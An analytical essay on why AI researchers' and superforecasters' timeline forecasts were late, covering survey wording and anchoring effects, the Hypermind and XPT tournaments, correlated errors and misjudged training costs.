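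But this is a poor comparison, because people concerned about AI risk had an audience that welcomed early dates. Also, some published forecasts are about AI that transforms the economy, and such AI need not be able to do every human task.

Oren Etzioni's 2016 poll of fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence has similar problems. Etzioni asked a more select group of researchers about superintelligence, which is a higher bar than HLMI. Any difference between the poll's results and those of the AI Impacts survey could therefore come from the question or the respondents, regardless of how private each group thought its answers were.

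A proper test would ask similar people the same question and vary only how visible they thought their answers were to colleagues. Suppose 30% of researchers privately think HLMI is more likely than not within 20 years, but only 20% will say so when colleagues can see their answers.

The organizers could randomly choose half the respondents to be told that their answers would be published with their names, and promise the other half anonymity. With 350 people in each group, the expected difference of 10 percentage points would be about three times its standard error, so the test would probably detect it. The main danger is that people with short timelines would quit after learning that they would be named. The organizers would have to record who dropped out after assignment, because otherwise dropouts could look like people who had changed their answers.

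Random assignment measures how public exposure changes people's answers, but it doesn't measure whether they also hold back on an anonymous form. Two other methods test for this by preventing the organizers from learning what any individual believes.

In a list experiment, one group sees four harmless statements and reports only how many they agree with. A second group sees the same four plus a fifth, that HLMI is more likely than not within 20 years. If the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.1, the difference of 0.3 means about 30% of the second group agreed with the fifth statement. The organizers can then compare this with the share who agree when asked directly.

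This privacy makes the estimate much less precise. If people's counts have a standard deviation of one, the estimate of 30% has a standard error of about 7.6 points with 350 people in each group. A real gap of 10 points could easily go undetected. Researchers also have to choose the harmless statements carefully, because anyone who agrees with all five has revealed her opinion.

**Randomized response.** Each respondent secretly rolls a die before answering whether HLMI is more likely than not within 20 years. She must say "yes" if she rolls a one and "no" if she rolls a six, and otherwise she answers truthfully. If π is the share who really believe it, the share who say "yes" will be

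λ = 1/6 + (4/6)π

so the organizers can recover π as (λ − 1/6) / (4/6). If 37% say "yes," the true share is about 30%, yet no single "yes" reveals what that person thinks. With 700 respondents the standard error is about 2.7 points, much better than for the list experiment. The method depends on people following the instructions, and someone anxious about looking foolish may refuse to say "yes" even when the die requires it.

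The AI Impacts surveys were large enough for some of these tests, since 1,714 people answered the HLMI question in 2023. The team randomly varied the wording of questions and, in a pilot that year, whether people were offered $50. But the published methods for the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds do not include a list experiment, randomized response or random variation in privacy. The NLP metasurvey also asked its questions directly.

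A different experiment could test whether colleagues influence sincere beliefs. The organizers could show a random half of respondents how widely their colleagues' dates varied, including how many were early, and then ask everyone for their own dates. If that half gave earlier dates than the other half, it would suggest that they had been relying on a mistaken picture of what the field believed.

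## Question wording and anchoring

AI Impacts tested whether wording changed people's forecasts, but not whether privacy did. In each round, the team randomly gave respondents different versions of the same question, so any large difference between the groups' answers came from the wording. Some of these differences were 50 years or more.

### Every task and every occupation

Answers differed most between the two questions about human-level AI. In 2016, according to AI Impacts, the median respondent who gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) put a 50% chance on it arriving within 40 years. Others first gave dates for several jobs and then for full automation of labor, and their median was 90 years. The gap was wider among people who gave probabilities instead of dates, who put the chance within twenty years at 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation.

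High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) covers every task, so it should arrive no earlier than full automation, but respondents put it decades earlier in all three rounds. The table shows the combined 50% dates that Grace and colleagues report.

| Round | HLMI | Full automation of labor | Gap in years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

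How much researchers' forecasts changed between 2016 and 2022 also depends on the question. Their HLMI date moved only one year earlier, but their date for full automation moved 28 years later. Part of the later shift in full automation could be chance, because few people answered that question in 2016. Even so, the full automation results alone would suggest that researchers had become much more pessimistic about AI progress.

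### Possible causes of the gap

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what caused the gap, but suggest several possibilities, including that respondents took full automation to mean that employers had replaced their workers, which would take longer than building the machines. The survey told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, but this is an easy mistake to make. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report published by the research organization RAND, describes the survey's full automation estimate as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability. Language models drafted most of the report, and human researchers checked it.

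Respondents may also have pictured physical work, such as plumbing, when they read "occupation" but only computer work when they read "task," and so given full automation a much later date. The jobs they named as likely to be among the last automated don't fit this explanation well. In 2023 the most common category was computer and mathematical jobs, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. In 2016, respondents also gave a median of 50 years for automating AI researchers, ten years longer than for HLMI. AI research is mostly mental work, so physical labor cannot explain why respondents gave it a later date than "every task."

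Only the HLMI question included the instruction to assume no major disruption to science, so anyone who expected a disruption had a reason to give full automation a later date. This could explain only a little of the gap. A respondent who otherwise gave both events a 10% chance within twenty years would answer 0.01% for full automation only if they thought disruption was 99.9% likely to prevent it. Some respondents may have written a tiny number just to mean "practically no chance," but the median dates were also 50 years apart.

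Question order is a more promising explanation. In the 2016 survey, respondents estimated when specific jobs would be automated before they reached the full automation question. Their median estimates were 10 years for truck drivers, 30 for surgeons, 13.5 for retail salespeople and 50 for AI researchers. They then thought of a job likely to be among the last automated, and their median estimate for it was 100 years. Full automation cannot come before the last job is automated, so to be consistent they had to give a date at least as late for full automation. Respondents asked about HLMI had not answered these questions first.

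If question order was the main cause, prompting researchers to think about specific obstacles made their dates later. This counts somewhat against the idea that researchers gave late dates because stigma had kept them from thinking about AGI. But thinking about obstacles doesn't necessarily make forecasts more accurate. Naming a job that seems impossible to automate makes the difficulties vivid, and the survey didn't prompt respondents to think equally hard about how the technology might improve.

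### Giving a date or giving a probability

The answer format affected forecasts even when the event stayed the same. In 2016 the people who gave dates put a 50% chance of HLMI 40 years away. The people who gave probabilities had median answers of 1% within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 30% within 40. A smooth curve through these three points reaches 50% after about 60 years, so the change of format moved the 50% date back by roughly 20 years. In 2023 the two formats gave combined 50% dates that were 17 and 34 years away.

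Grace and colleagues found that question format affected the answers to every forecasting question in the 2016 survey, including those about narrow tasks. For example, Alexander points out that when respondents were asked about AI sorting unfamiliar images into classes, those who gave a date put even odds at about 2020, while those who gave probabilities put them at 2026. Earlier studies of forecasting had found the same kind of difference but did not clearly show which format was more accurate, so the team gave the two formats equal weight in its headline dates.

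Stigma is an unlikely cause of this effect. AI Impacts had tried many of the questions on Mechanical Turk workers, who do small online tasks for pay, and these workers also gave later forecasts when asked for probabilities. They had no standing among AI researchers to lose. AI researchers themselves would have risked little by predicting that a program would soon sort images.

Anchoring is a better candidate, because even an irrelevant number can pull people's estimates toward it. In a well-known experiment described in 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number. When people then estimated the percentage, the median was 25% among those who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65. Paying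 people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

Tversky and Kahneman also found that people can anchor on their own partial calculations. They gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upward too little.

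Something similar could have happened to the survey respondents. A researcher who gives probabilities starts with a low number for ten years, perhaps 1%, and may not raise it enough for forty, which makes the forecast too late. A researcher who gives dates starts with the year in which the chance reaches 10%, perhaps 15 years away, and may not move far enough to reach 50%, which makes the forecast too early. This pattern fits the results. If both mistakes occurred, the best estimate would lie somewhere between the estimates from the two formats.

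But anchoring could explain a difference in either direction, and nobody could have predicted which without knowing the number people anchored on. The survey gave half of the respondents the periods 10, 20 and 40 years, and those numbers could have been anchors themselves. They would then have pulled someone who privately expected HLMI in 80 years toward an earlier date, yet this half gave the later forecasts.

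Asking for the year in which HLMI becomes 90% likely also nudges respondents to accept that it will almost certainly arrive. Some resisted and wrote "never" or "infinity," which the team recorded as 100 million years. Respondents asked for probabilities instead can express the same doubt by giving a low number for the longest period.

Other respondents seem to have misunderstood the task. In 2023, 196 people gave at least one set of probabilities that fell as the deadline moved further away, which is impossible because anything that happens within ten years also happens within twenty. A few gave numbers that added up to 100%, as if each deadline marked a separate period. The team removed these answers, but they suggest that some of the remaining ones were hasty too.

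### A wording effect of nearly six orders of magnitude

The most extreme wording effect in this area concerns the risk of human extinction. Ezra Karger and colleagues studied it alongside a tournament for experts and superforecasters that ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* introduces the tournament. College graduates in a separate survey gave a median estimate of 2% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

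In a follow-up, Karger and colleagues showed people from the same sample some examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then asked them to fill in X in "1 in X." The median answer for extinction from AI was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower than 2%.

The examples and the way people expressed the probability had both changed, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Percentages may have contributed to the high estimate as much as the examples contributed to the low one, since people who see a percent sign tend to think of numbers between 1 and 99. Grace and colleagues suggest that AI researchers' expertise and training in mathematics might make them less susceptible to these effects. The effect on timelines is also likely to be smaller, because forecast dates can vary much less than estimates of a tiny probability. But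 the study shows that an average of unconsidered answers can reveal very little about what people believe.

### Future dates for past achievements

In 2022 many respondents gave future dates for things AI had already done. Pluribus beat top poker players in 2019, but the median respondent expected AI to be able to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. Respondents also expected AI to write simple Python code and sort images into unfamiliar classes in 2025, though Alexander judged that AI had reached both milestones in 2021.

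Respondents may have thought it was a trick question. If asked how many years remain until AI can play poker well, a researcher might assume that the organizers know it can't yet, and that the milestone must be harder than it sounds. A few people did answer zero. Alexander doubted that confusion was the whole explanation, because respondents expected similar waits for the milestones that ChatGPT met within months. Zach Stein-Perlman's objection that language models had not really met the Python milestone would excuse the forecasts for it, but the poker forecasts are harder to excuse.

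Respondents probably didn't give late dates for poker out of fear for their reputations, since nobody would have thought less of a researcher for knowing about a famous result from three years earlier. So the survey could produce dates at least five years too late without any apparent stigma, and the same habits could have made its HLMI dates too late.

Alexander also compared the milestone dates forecast in 2016 with those forecast in 2022. Over those six years, the median milestone moved three years later, exactly halfway between keeping its original date and staying the same number of years away. Of the 32 milestones, 27 moved later, seven of them by six years or more, and five moved earlier. The average shift was only about one year because three milestones (the Putnam competition, publishable theorems and writing a bestseller) moved much earlier. About 94% of the 2022 respondents had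 not taken part in 2016, so most of them were not repeating their own old answers.

### Platt's law

"Platt's law," a half-serious rule among people who study AI forecasts, is that forecasts put powerful AI about thirty years away whenever they are made. It is named after the writer Charles Platt. Yudkowsky thought that thirty years sounded reasonable to forecasters in the 1980s and still did in 2020. In his dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a character based on him teases a representative of Open Philanthropy for building an elaborate model that happened to arrive at thirty years.

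Alexander explains why thirty years would be a convenient answer. It is far enough away that nobody will ask which current research could get there in time, but near enough that the forecaster doesn't have to name an obstacle that will block progress indefinitely. Listeners might still be alive by then, but the forecaster will probably have retired.

The AI Impacts surveys fit the law only loosely. The forecast date for HLMI was 45 years away in 2016, 37 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. The forecast for full automation went from 120 years away to 142 and then to 93. Both forecasts dropped sharply in 2023, after a year of striking progress in AI.

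Forecasts that stay a constant number of years away don't always mean that people are making up numbers. A forecaster who thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year should also give a constant distance. This defense works for HLMI and perhaps for a few of the hardest milestones, but not for the 2022 poker forecasts, because AI had already reached that milestone.

### The dispute over what the gap shows

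In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky cited the gap between forecasts for HLMI and for full automation as evidence for his view that talk of distant AGI was mostly a social performance. He wrote that this happens when people have to give an estimate they cannot make and there is "a social sense of what the desirable verbal behavior is supposed to be."

The gap between the two answers is good evidence that many respondents had no settled estimate. A researcher who had concluded that machines would outperform people at everything in about 40 years should not have answered 90 because the survey mentioned occupations such as truck driver. The same is true if she was shifting her private estimate toward a more respectable date, since she would have had much the same reason to shift both answers.

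The gap between the two forecasts is much weaker evidence that social pressure determined the answers of researchers who had no estimate of their own. If researchers were embarrassed by AGI, they should have been most reluctant to predict "high-level machine intelligence" soon, because it sounds most like AGI. Yet they gave it an earlier date than the end of all human jobs. Yudkowsky's explanation could still be right if predicting the end of all human jobs seemed even less respectable than predicting machines that were better at everything. But the same researchers were willing to say that truck drivers could be replaced within ten years, so they weren't avoiding all predictions of lost jobs.

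Alexander's simpler explanation is that people made up an opinion on the spot. He compares the survey to a 2010 poll in which more people supported military service by "gays" than by "homosexuals." The choice of word would not have swayed people with strong views, but it could sway those without a clear opinion. Many AI researchers worked on computer vision or robot arms and may never have thought about human-level AI in the survey's terms.

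He also suggests that respondents may have made up a number by asking themselves what timeline would sound supportive of the field without making them seem like a "rosy-eyed optimist who expects miracles," rather than by consulting their expertise. This combines Alexander's view that respondents have no estimate with Yudkowsky's view that they give a respectable answer. It would also explain the milestone dates, since the number of years that sounds right for a fairly hard problem would be about the same in 2022 as in 2016.

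A theory of respectable distances can fit almost any result, and Alexander doesn't explain why 40 years would be respectable for HLMI but 90 for full automation. People can also choose moderate numbers without fearing stigma. They presumably did so for laundry and Angry Birds, where a bold forecast was not embarrassing, and some of those dates turned out to be too early.

### Results that would separate the explanations

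The existing surveys cannot show whether order or wording caused the gap, because everyone who answered about full automation had answered about individual jobs first. The organizers could fix this by dividing respondents into four groups. Two would answer about HLMI and two about full automation, and one group in each pair would see the list of jobs first.

If question order caused the gap, the two groups that saw the list would give later dates than the other two, whichever event they were asked about. If the groups asked about full automation gave later dates with or without the list, something about the phrase itself would be responsible. That could still be social pressure, or a misunderstanding about adoption or physical work. A short test of whether respondents understood the definition would help rule out misunderstanding. Asking engineers outside AI the same questions would help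 test for social pressure, because they have no standing in the field. If their answers showed a gap of the same size, stigma would not be necessary to explain it.

A different experiment could separate anchoring from social influence. Before estimating the number of years until HLMI, each respondent would see the number 20 or 60. Half would be told that the number was drawn at random, and half that it was the typical answer of well-known researchers. Suppose that seeing 60 instead of 20 made the average forecast 12 years later when the number was described as random and 15 years later when it was attributed to researchers. Anchoring would then account for 12 of the 15 years, and the researchers' authority would account for the other three. Those three years might still reflect sensible learning from experts rather than fear of disagreeing with them.

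If the second figure were 30 years instead of 15, the theory of respectable distances would look much stronger. That result would show that people without their own estimate rely heavily on what they think the field believes.

One question in the surveys avoids dates almost entirely. The team asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI, and how much of the gap between its performance when they started and human-level performance had closed since. If someone had worked in an area for five years and thought a fifth of the gap had closed, the rest would take another 20 years at the same pace. In 2023 the median projection was 19 years, according to Grace and colleagues, compared with 24 years for HLMI.

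If respondents were giving later HLMI dates to sound respectable, this indirect question should have produced a much earlier answer. The answer was only five years earlier, and even that difference is hard to interpret. Each respondent judged a single area, while HLMI requires machines to outperform people in all of them, so HLMI should come later. On the other hand, the calculation assumed a constant pace, and most respondents thought progress had sped up. The result also comes from 2023, when any stigma had probably weakened.

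### How a stigma effect would compare

A stigma effect of 10 or 20 years would matter to anyone planning for AGI, but it would be smaller than the 69-year difference that asking about occupations instead of tasks made in 2023. Even under generous assumptions, the regional differences in the 2016 survey allowed for a stigma delay of at most 15 years. Asking for probabilities instead of dates made a difference of 17 years in 2023. Sarma and colleagues put the effect of framing within a single definition a little lower, at 10 to 15 years.

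This makes it hard to say how wrong the experts were. A critic who says researchers expected human-level AI around 2060 is using their answers to the HLMI question. Answers to the full automation question in the same survey would support a date in the 2130s or later. Anyone dividing the error between stigma and other causes first has to decide which answer to treat as the researchers' forecast.

A large wording effect doesn't rule out a stigma effect. If stigma had made the answers to every version of the question 15 years too late, comparing the versions wouldn't reveal it.

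Wording also explains less of the lateness than these gaps suggest. The headline date comes from the HLMI question, which gave much earlier dates than the full automation question, so the 69-year gap between them did not delay it. Combining the two answer formats did make it later. In 2023 the people who gave dates put HLMI 17 years away, and including those who gave probabilities raised the figure to 24. The seven-year difference is an error only if the people who gave dates were closer to the truth, which nobody knows yet.

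## Honest error and forecasters outside the field

Researchers could also have given late dates because they honestly misjudged how fast AI would improve. If so, people with no career in AI to protect should have made similar mistakes. In two forecasting competitions, held in 2021 and 2022, such people made predictions that can now be checked.

### The Hypermind contest

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI progress through Hypermind, a platform where people compete for money by predicting accurately. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI would reach on each of several benchmarks by June 30 of each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks tested language models. MATH contains problems from high-school mathematics contests, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on subjects from high-school to professional level.

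The best published score on MATH was then about 7%. The forecasters expected it to reach about 13% by June 2022, and according to Planned Obsolescence, they thought even a score above 20% was extremely unlikely. It reached 50%. They expected 57% on MMLU, and the result was 68%.

These forecasters were not pessimistic about every test. They predicted that AI would score 73% on recognizing actions in video, and it scored 75%. On a test of resisting images altered to fool it, AI did slightly worse than they had predicted.

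The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the prizes averaged only about $20 per person for each question. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record and a particular interest in AI, to predict AI's MATH score in 2026. AI's score in 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

Steinhardt had expected less progress than the Hypermind forecasters did. They predicted 52% on MATH by 2025, and he wrote that he wasn't sure his own range would have reached 50%. He also had the impression that most of his colleagues expected slower progress than he did.

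The stigma claim predicts this order, with people inside the field more cautious than people outside it. But the support is weak because it rests on one professor's doubts and his sense of what others thought. A guess about an exam score is also very different from a claim about AGI, and Steinhardt published his doubts while running a contest to find out whether they were justified.

The order reversed the following year. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) scored predictions from summer and autumn 2022. His own forecasts for June 2023 did well, with the MATH result at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th. The Hypermind forecasters badly underestimated MMLU again. In July 2022 their median for the following June was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two already published methods would give about 74%. The result was 86.4%. A participant suggested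 that forecasters who knew little about the subject had anchored on the current score, which Hypermind displayed.

Steinhardt ranked AI experts who made formal predictions in 2022 above the generalist forecasters. He had previously thought the experts were worse, based on informal hallway conversations. He guessed that the formal predictions were better partly because experts who volunteer a forecast are more likely to be right, and partly because they put in more effort. Researchers had little reputation at stake when predicting a benchmark score, so fear of stigma among colleagues would explain the difference less well than if the hallway conversations had been about AGI.

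### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The second competition was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which Ezra Karger and colleagues ran for the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy but usually no expertise in the subject, and experts on AI and other possible threats to humanity. They worked in teams, with rewards for accurate forecasts and for explanations that helped others forecast better.

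By mid-2025 the organizers could score 38 of the 172 questions. The table shows the probabilities that participants had given to results that AI later achieved, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). QuALITY tests how well a model answers questions about long passages.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | AI experts |
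| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by much more, but both were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tons that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

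A general reluctance to predict fast technological change therefore doesn't explain the superforecasters' errors on AI. But they tended to predict slower progress than the experts did in both fields, which made them more accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture and less accurate about AI. Forecasters who routinely discount specialists' expectations will often be right. The superforecasters had also earned their reputations mostly on questions about politics and economics, where few things change as fast as language models did.

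Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither beat a simple rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, those rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. So an honest forecaster who habitually expected little change would have done well on most of the tournament but badly on the AI questions.

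### What the outsiders' errors imply

The superforecasters did not depend on AI researchers for jobs, grants or respect, and the tournament rewarded them for accuracy, yet they made the larger error. Fear of losing standing in AI research is therefore not needed to explain why forecasts underestimated the speed of AI progress.

The argument shows only that such forecasts can arise without career stigma. Conference authors might have shared all the superforecasters' blind spots and also feared ridicule. The gap between the tournament's superforecasters and its AI experts is also a poor guide to how much stigma affected ordinary researchers, because those experts may also have had little to fear. People who join a tournament about threats to humanity are probably more comfortable with early dates than a typical author at a machine learning conference.

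Comparing the superforecasters directly with the conference authors is more useful. The tournament asked when a single AI system would pass a two-hour Turing test against a hostile questioner, answer questions across many expert fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn a difficult Atari game. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives median dates for this "advanced AI" of 2060 for the superforecasters and 2046 for the nine AI experts who answered.

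That summer, the AI Impacts respondents had also given 2060, but for HLMI, which includes physical work and is much harder to achieve than what the outsiders were forecasting. If researchers had been hiding or suppressing early dates, outsiders with similar knowledge should have given earlier dates than the researchers did.

The superforecasters' other answers were even more skeptical, although they varied greatly with the wording. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a median 13% chance of AGI by 2070, and the AI experts gave 20%. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labor, or an equally profound transformation. These figures suggest a much later date than the AI Impacts one for HLMI, but the definition mentions human labor, and AI Impacts respondents gave a date in the 2160s when asked in 2022 about full automation of labor. About 26% of the superforecasters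 put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or higher, while 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years, a deadline only two years later. Many of them, like the researchers, seem not to have had a settled view.

### Whether outsiders borrowed the experts' caution

Superforecasters could have picked up late dates from researchers who played down AI in public, without feeling any stigma themselves.

The tournament teams had to write summaries of their reasoning, and these show some deference to experts. One team cited the AI Impacts survey and wrote that the survey's timeline had become eight years shorter since 2016, because the date had gone from 45 years away to 37. Six of those years had passed in the meantime, so the forecast date itself had moved only two years earlier on the figures then available. A forecaster who learned about AI in this way could have picked up a bias from the survey.

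But the teams mostly cited expert opinion as a reason for earlier dates. The same team pointed to Ajeya Cotra and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had both studied the subject for years, and said "it may be wise to defer somewhat" to such people. Another wrote that most experts expected AGI within one to three decades. A superforecaster who believed this and still forecast 2060 was rejecting what she took to be the experts' view. However, several teams cited experts who thought deep learning would need further breakthroughs, so the teams did hear about researchers' doubts.

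The benchmark questions provide a cleaner test because forecasters had no well-known survey date to copy. Anyone predicting a MATH score had to work from published results and technical papers. The benchmark's creators had written in 2021 that scores were "increasing very slowly with model size" and that substantial progress would need better algorithms. A forecaster who relied on this would have been misled, but the creators were describing their measurements, and they seem unlikely to have lost standing by reporting a steeper trend.

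Borrowed caution therefore could explain part of the superforecasters' date for advanced AI, but it explains little of their error on benchmarks.

### Whether outsiders had a norm of their own

Superforecasters, too, have reputations that depend on seeming careful, and confident talk of imminent AGI might have sounded careless to them for much the same reason it did to academics.

The written summaries show a clear suspicion of early dates. One team noted that Kurzweil's bold claims had not come true. Another thought that the record of AI experts and enthusiasts showed "extreme optimism." A third thought the field so uncertain, and so short of genuine expertise, that people who predicted early AGI deserved less weight. Uncertainty is a reason to doubt late dates too, so this argument also assumes that early predictions fail more often. The team had some grounds for assuming this, because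 many famous early predictions had failed, and it might have reached the same conclusion even if there had been no stigma against predicting early AGI.

The superforecasters also converged during the tournament. The spread of their median dates for advanced AI fell by 38%, while the spread among the AI experts rose by 35%. There were only nine experts, so one person could have caused much of the increase. The superforecasters' convergence is more reliable because it is based on more than 30 people. A reader of the Planned Obsolescence post took the tournament's low spending forecasts as a sign of groupthink, arguing that superforecasters learn to defer to one another because the others are usually right.

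The tournament's scoring may have encouraged participants to conform. The organizers couldn't wait until 2100 to pay them, so for long-range questions they used "reciprocal scoring," which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. Someone who privately expected AGI in 2035 would have earned more by reporting a date closer to the group's. This incentive came from the payment rules rather than from stigma, and it can't explain errors on questions that the organizers could check against events within a few years.

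A norm of sobriety therefore probably did affect the superforecasters' AGI dates. Expanding the stigma claim to include this norm would turn it from a claim about AI researchers punishing each other into a broader one about how careful people in general respond to dramatic predictions. Memories of AI winters and contempt for AGI research would no longer be central to the claim.

### One surprise shared by hundreds of people

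When hundreds of people err in the same direction, they may all have relied on the same mistaken assumption rather than responded to a shared pressure.

In their paper on the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues gave several reasons to think AI experts might forecast well. One was that combining many people's predictions can greatly improve on the prediction of one person chosen at random. This works because individual errors partly cancel out, and it works much less well when people share the same error. Suppose each forecast has a typical error (standard deviation) of σ years, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of the average of n forecasts is then

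σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The 2016 survey had 352 respondents. If each person's forecast were typically off by 20 years and their errors were independent, the average would usually be off by only about one year. With a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, it would usually be off by about 11 years. The survey would then be about as informative as three independent forecasters, and adding thousands more respondents would barely help.

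The most important shared assumption was about scale. Language models were improving largely because companies trained bigger models on more data with more computing power, and forecasters had to guess whether this would keep working. Someone who expected the gains to run out soon would have predicted slow progress on essays, programming, mathematics and AGI. If most of the field expected this, then its forecasts on all these subjects would have been too late because of the same mistake.

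The same reasoning applies to the number of events that surprised people. If the four AI results in the tournament had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would occur. If improvements in language models caused all four, the chance could have been as high as 2.3%, or 1 in 43. A chance of 1 in 32,000 would suggest that something was very wrong with the forecasters' judgment, while 1 in 43 is compatible with a bad but ordinary miss.

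Stigma and honest error would both produce correlated errors, because a social norm would also push many people's forecasts in the same direction. The number of researchers who gave late dates is therefore almost no help in deciding which explanation is right.

### Sudden jumps and private results

A single Google model, Minerva, raised the best published score on MATH from about 7% to 50%. Google published the result on June 29, 2022, one day before the contest's deadline. If the deadline had been two days earlier, the best score would still have been about 7%, and the Hypermind forecasters would have looked too optimistic for predicting 13%.

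The forecasters still deserve some blame for being so sure that the score would stay below 20%. The Minerva paper mentioned an earlier unpublished result of about 20%, so a moderately higher score was achievable before Google's large improvement. But the size of their measured error depended heavily on the timing of one announcement.

The leap also surprised the tournament's superforecasters. In the first round, they were 95% confident that no AI would exceed 55% on MATH by 2024, when AI had just reached 50% or was about to. Steinhardt thinks they missed Minerva, and that the AI experts may have done better only because they had heard about it. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the final round. One participant cited the failure of the earlier Hypermind predictions as "a warning to not underestimate future progress." People who are honestly mistaken should revise their forecasts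 when they see new evidence, and the superforecasters did so within months.

Some of the relevant evidence was secret. One person who took part in both competitions declined to forecast the MMLU score because they had known GPT-4's result many months before the public did. A university researcher who filled out the AI Impacts survey in the summer of 2022 would not normally have known about unpublished results like this. An ordinary machine learning professor was therefore in some ways an outsider when forecasting what the largest models would soon be able to do.

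This could explain why publishing at a leading conference gave researchers so little advantage in predicting language models. Someone who worked on robot arms or optimization theory knew a great deal about AI, but the facts that mattered most were how much a few companies were spending and what they had seen in unpublished tests.

### The cost of training

The tournament's forecasts of spending are the clearest case of a large error with no plausible connection to stigma, since predicting that technology companies would buy more computers would not have made a forecaster look like a crank.

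Participants estimated the computing cost of the most expensive AI experiment by the end of 2024. The superforecasters' median was $35 million, while Cotra had predicted in 2020 that the figure would reach $1 billion by 2025. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, found that the superforecasters' estimate was already too low in 2023.

It soon looked much worse. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $500 million on the final training runs for the models it released, and several billion more on other research computing. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said leading developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year, according to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024).

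For 2030, the tournament's superforecasters and experts expected the largest training run to cost only $100 million to $180 million. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to show that the record cost rose about tenfold between GPT-4's release in 2023 and July 2026, to hundreds of millions of dollars, so it passed the 2030 forecast at least four years early. Cotra's prediction of $1 billion by 2025 was too high on the same measure, which spreads the price of the chips over their working life.

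The teams gave plausible reasons for their low figures. Training costs seemed to have stayed at around $10 million for a few years, and Meta and Google were cutting budgets. The teams also thought that cheaper chips and better algorithms would offset the growing size of models, and that a shortage of text would limit that size. One team wondered whether researchers had only been "showing off" with expensive models and would now stop. On a related question about the price of computing power, some forecasters made the cruder mistake of using outdated figures, and unknowingly predicted that future prices would be higher than current ones.

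An error about spending can move an AGI date by decades. In 2023 Epoch AI published a model that uses trends in spending, hardware and algorithms to estimate when AI will transform the economy. With Epoch's inputs, the median date was 2036. In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar replaced Epoch's figures for spending and algorithmic progress with the superforecasters' and got 2065. Spending growth made the most difference. Epoch put it at 34% to 91% a year, and the superforecasters put it at 6% to 11%.

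That is a delay of 29 years from mistakes about budgets and algorithms, almost twice the 15 years that stigma could account for in the 2016 survey under generous assumptions. The comparison is rough because the result depends on one model centered on computing power. The superforecasters also did not reason as the model does. Their inputs gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but they said 3.75% when the organizers asked them directly. Their low forecasts of spending can't explain that gap. They either doubted that more computing power would lead to such AI or had a much more demanding event in mind, since the survey had defined transformative AI as economic growth of more than 15% in a year.

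### Waiting for a six

An honest forecaster can expect a long wait right up to the moment the event happens. Suppose someone rolls a fair die until it lands on six. Before the first roll, the expected number of rolls is six. After 20 failures, the expected number of further rolls is still six, because past rolls don't affect future ones. The same forecast made just before the winning roll turns out to be five rolls too long.

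Forecasts made just before a six are all too long by the same amount, even if the forecaster understands the die perfectly. The first forecasts from many games are a fairer sample. Some games end on the first roll and others take 20 or more, but the errors average out to zero.

The 2022 AI Impacts survey is notorious partly because ChatGPT came out a few months later. Judging researchers by it is a bit like judging a forecaster only by the prediction she made just before an unlikely event. ChatGPT met five of the survey's milestones at once, but if a single advance was responsible, they count as one unlikely event rather than five.

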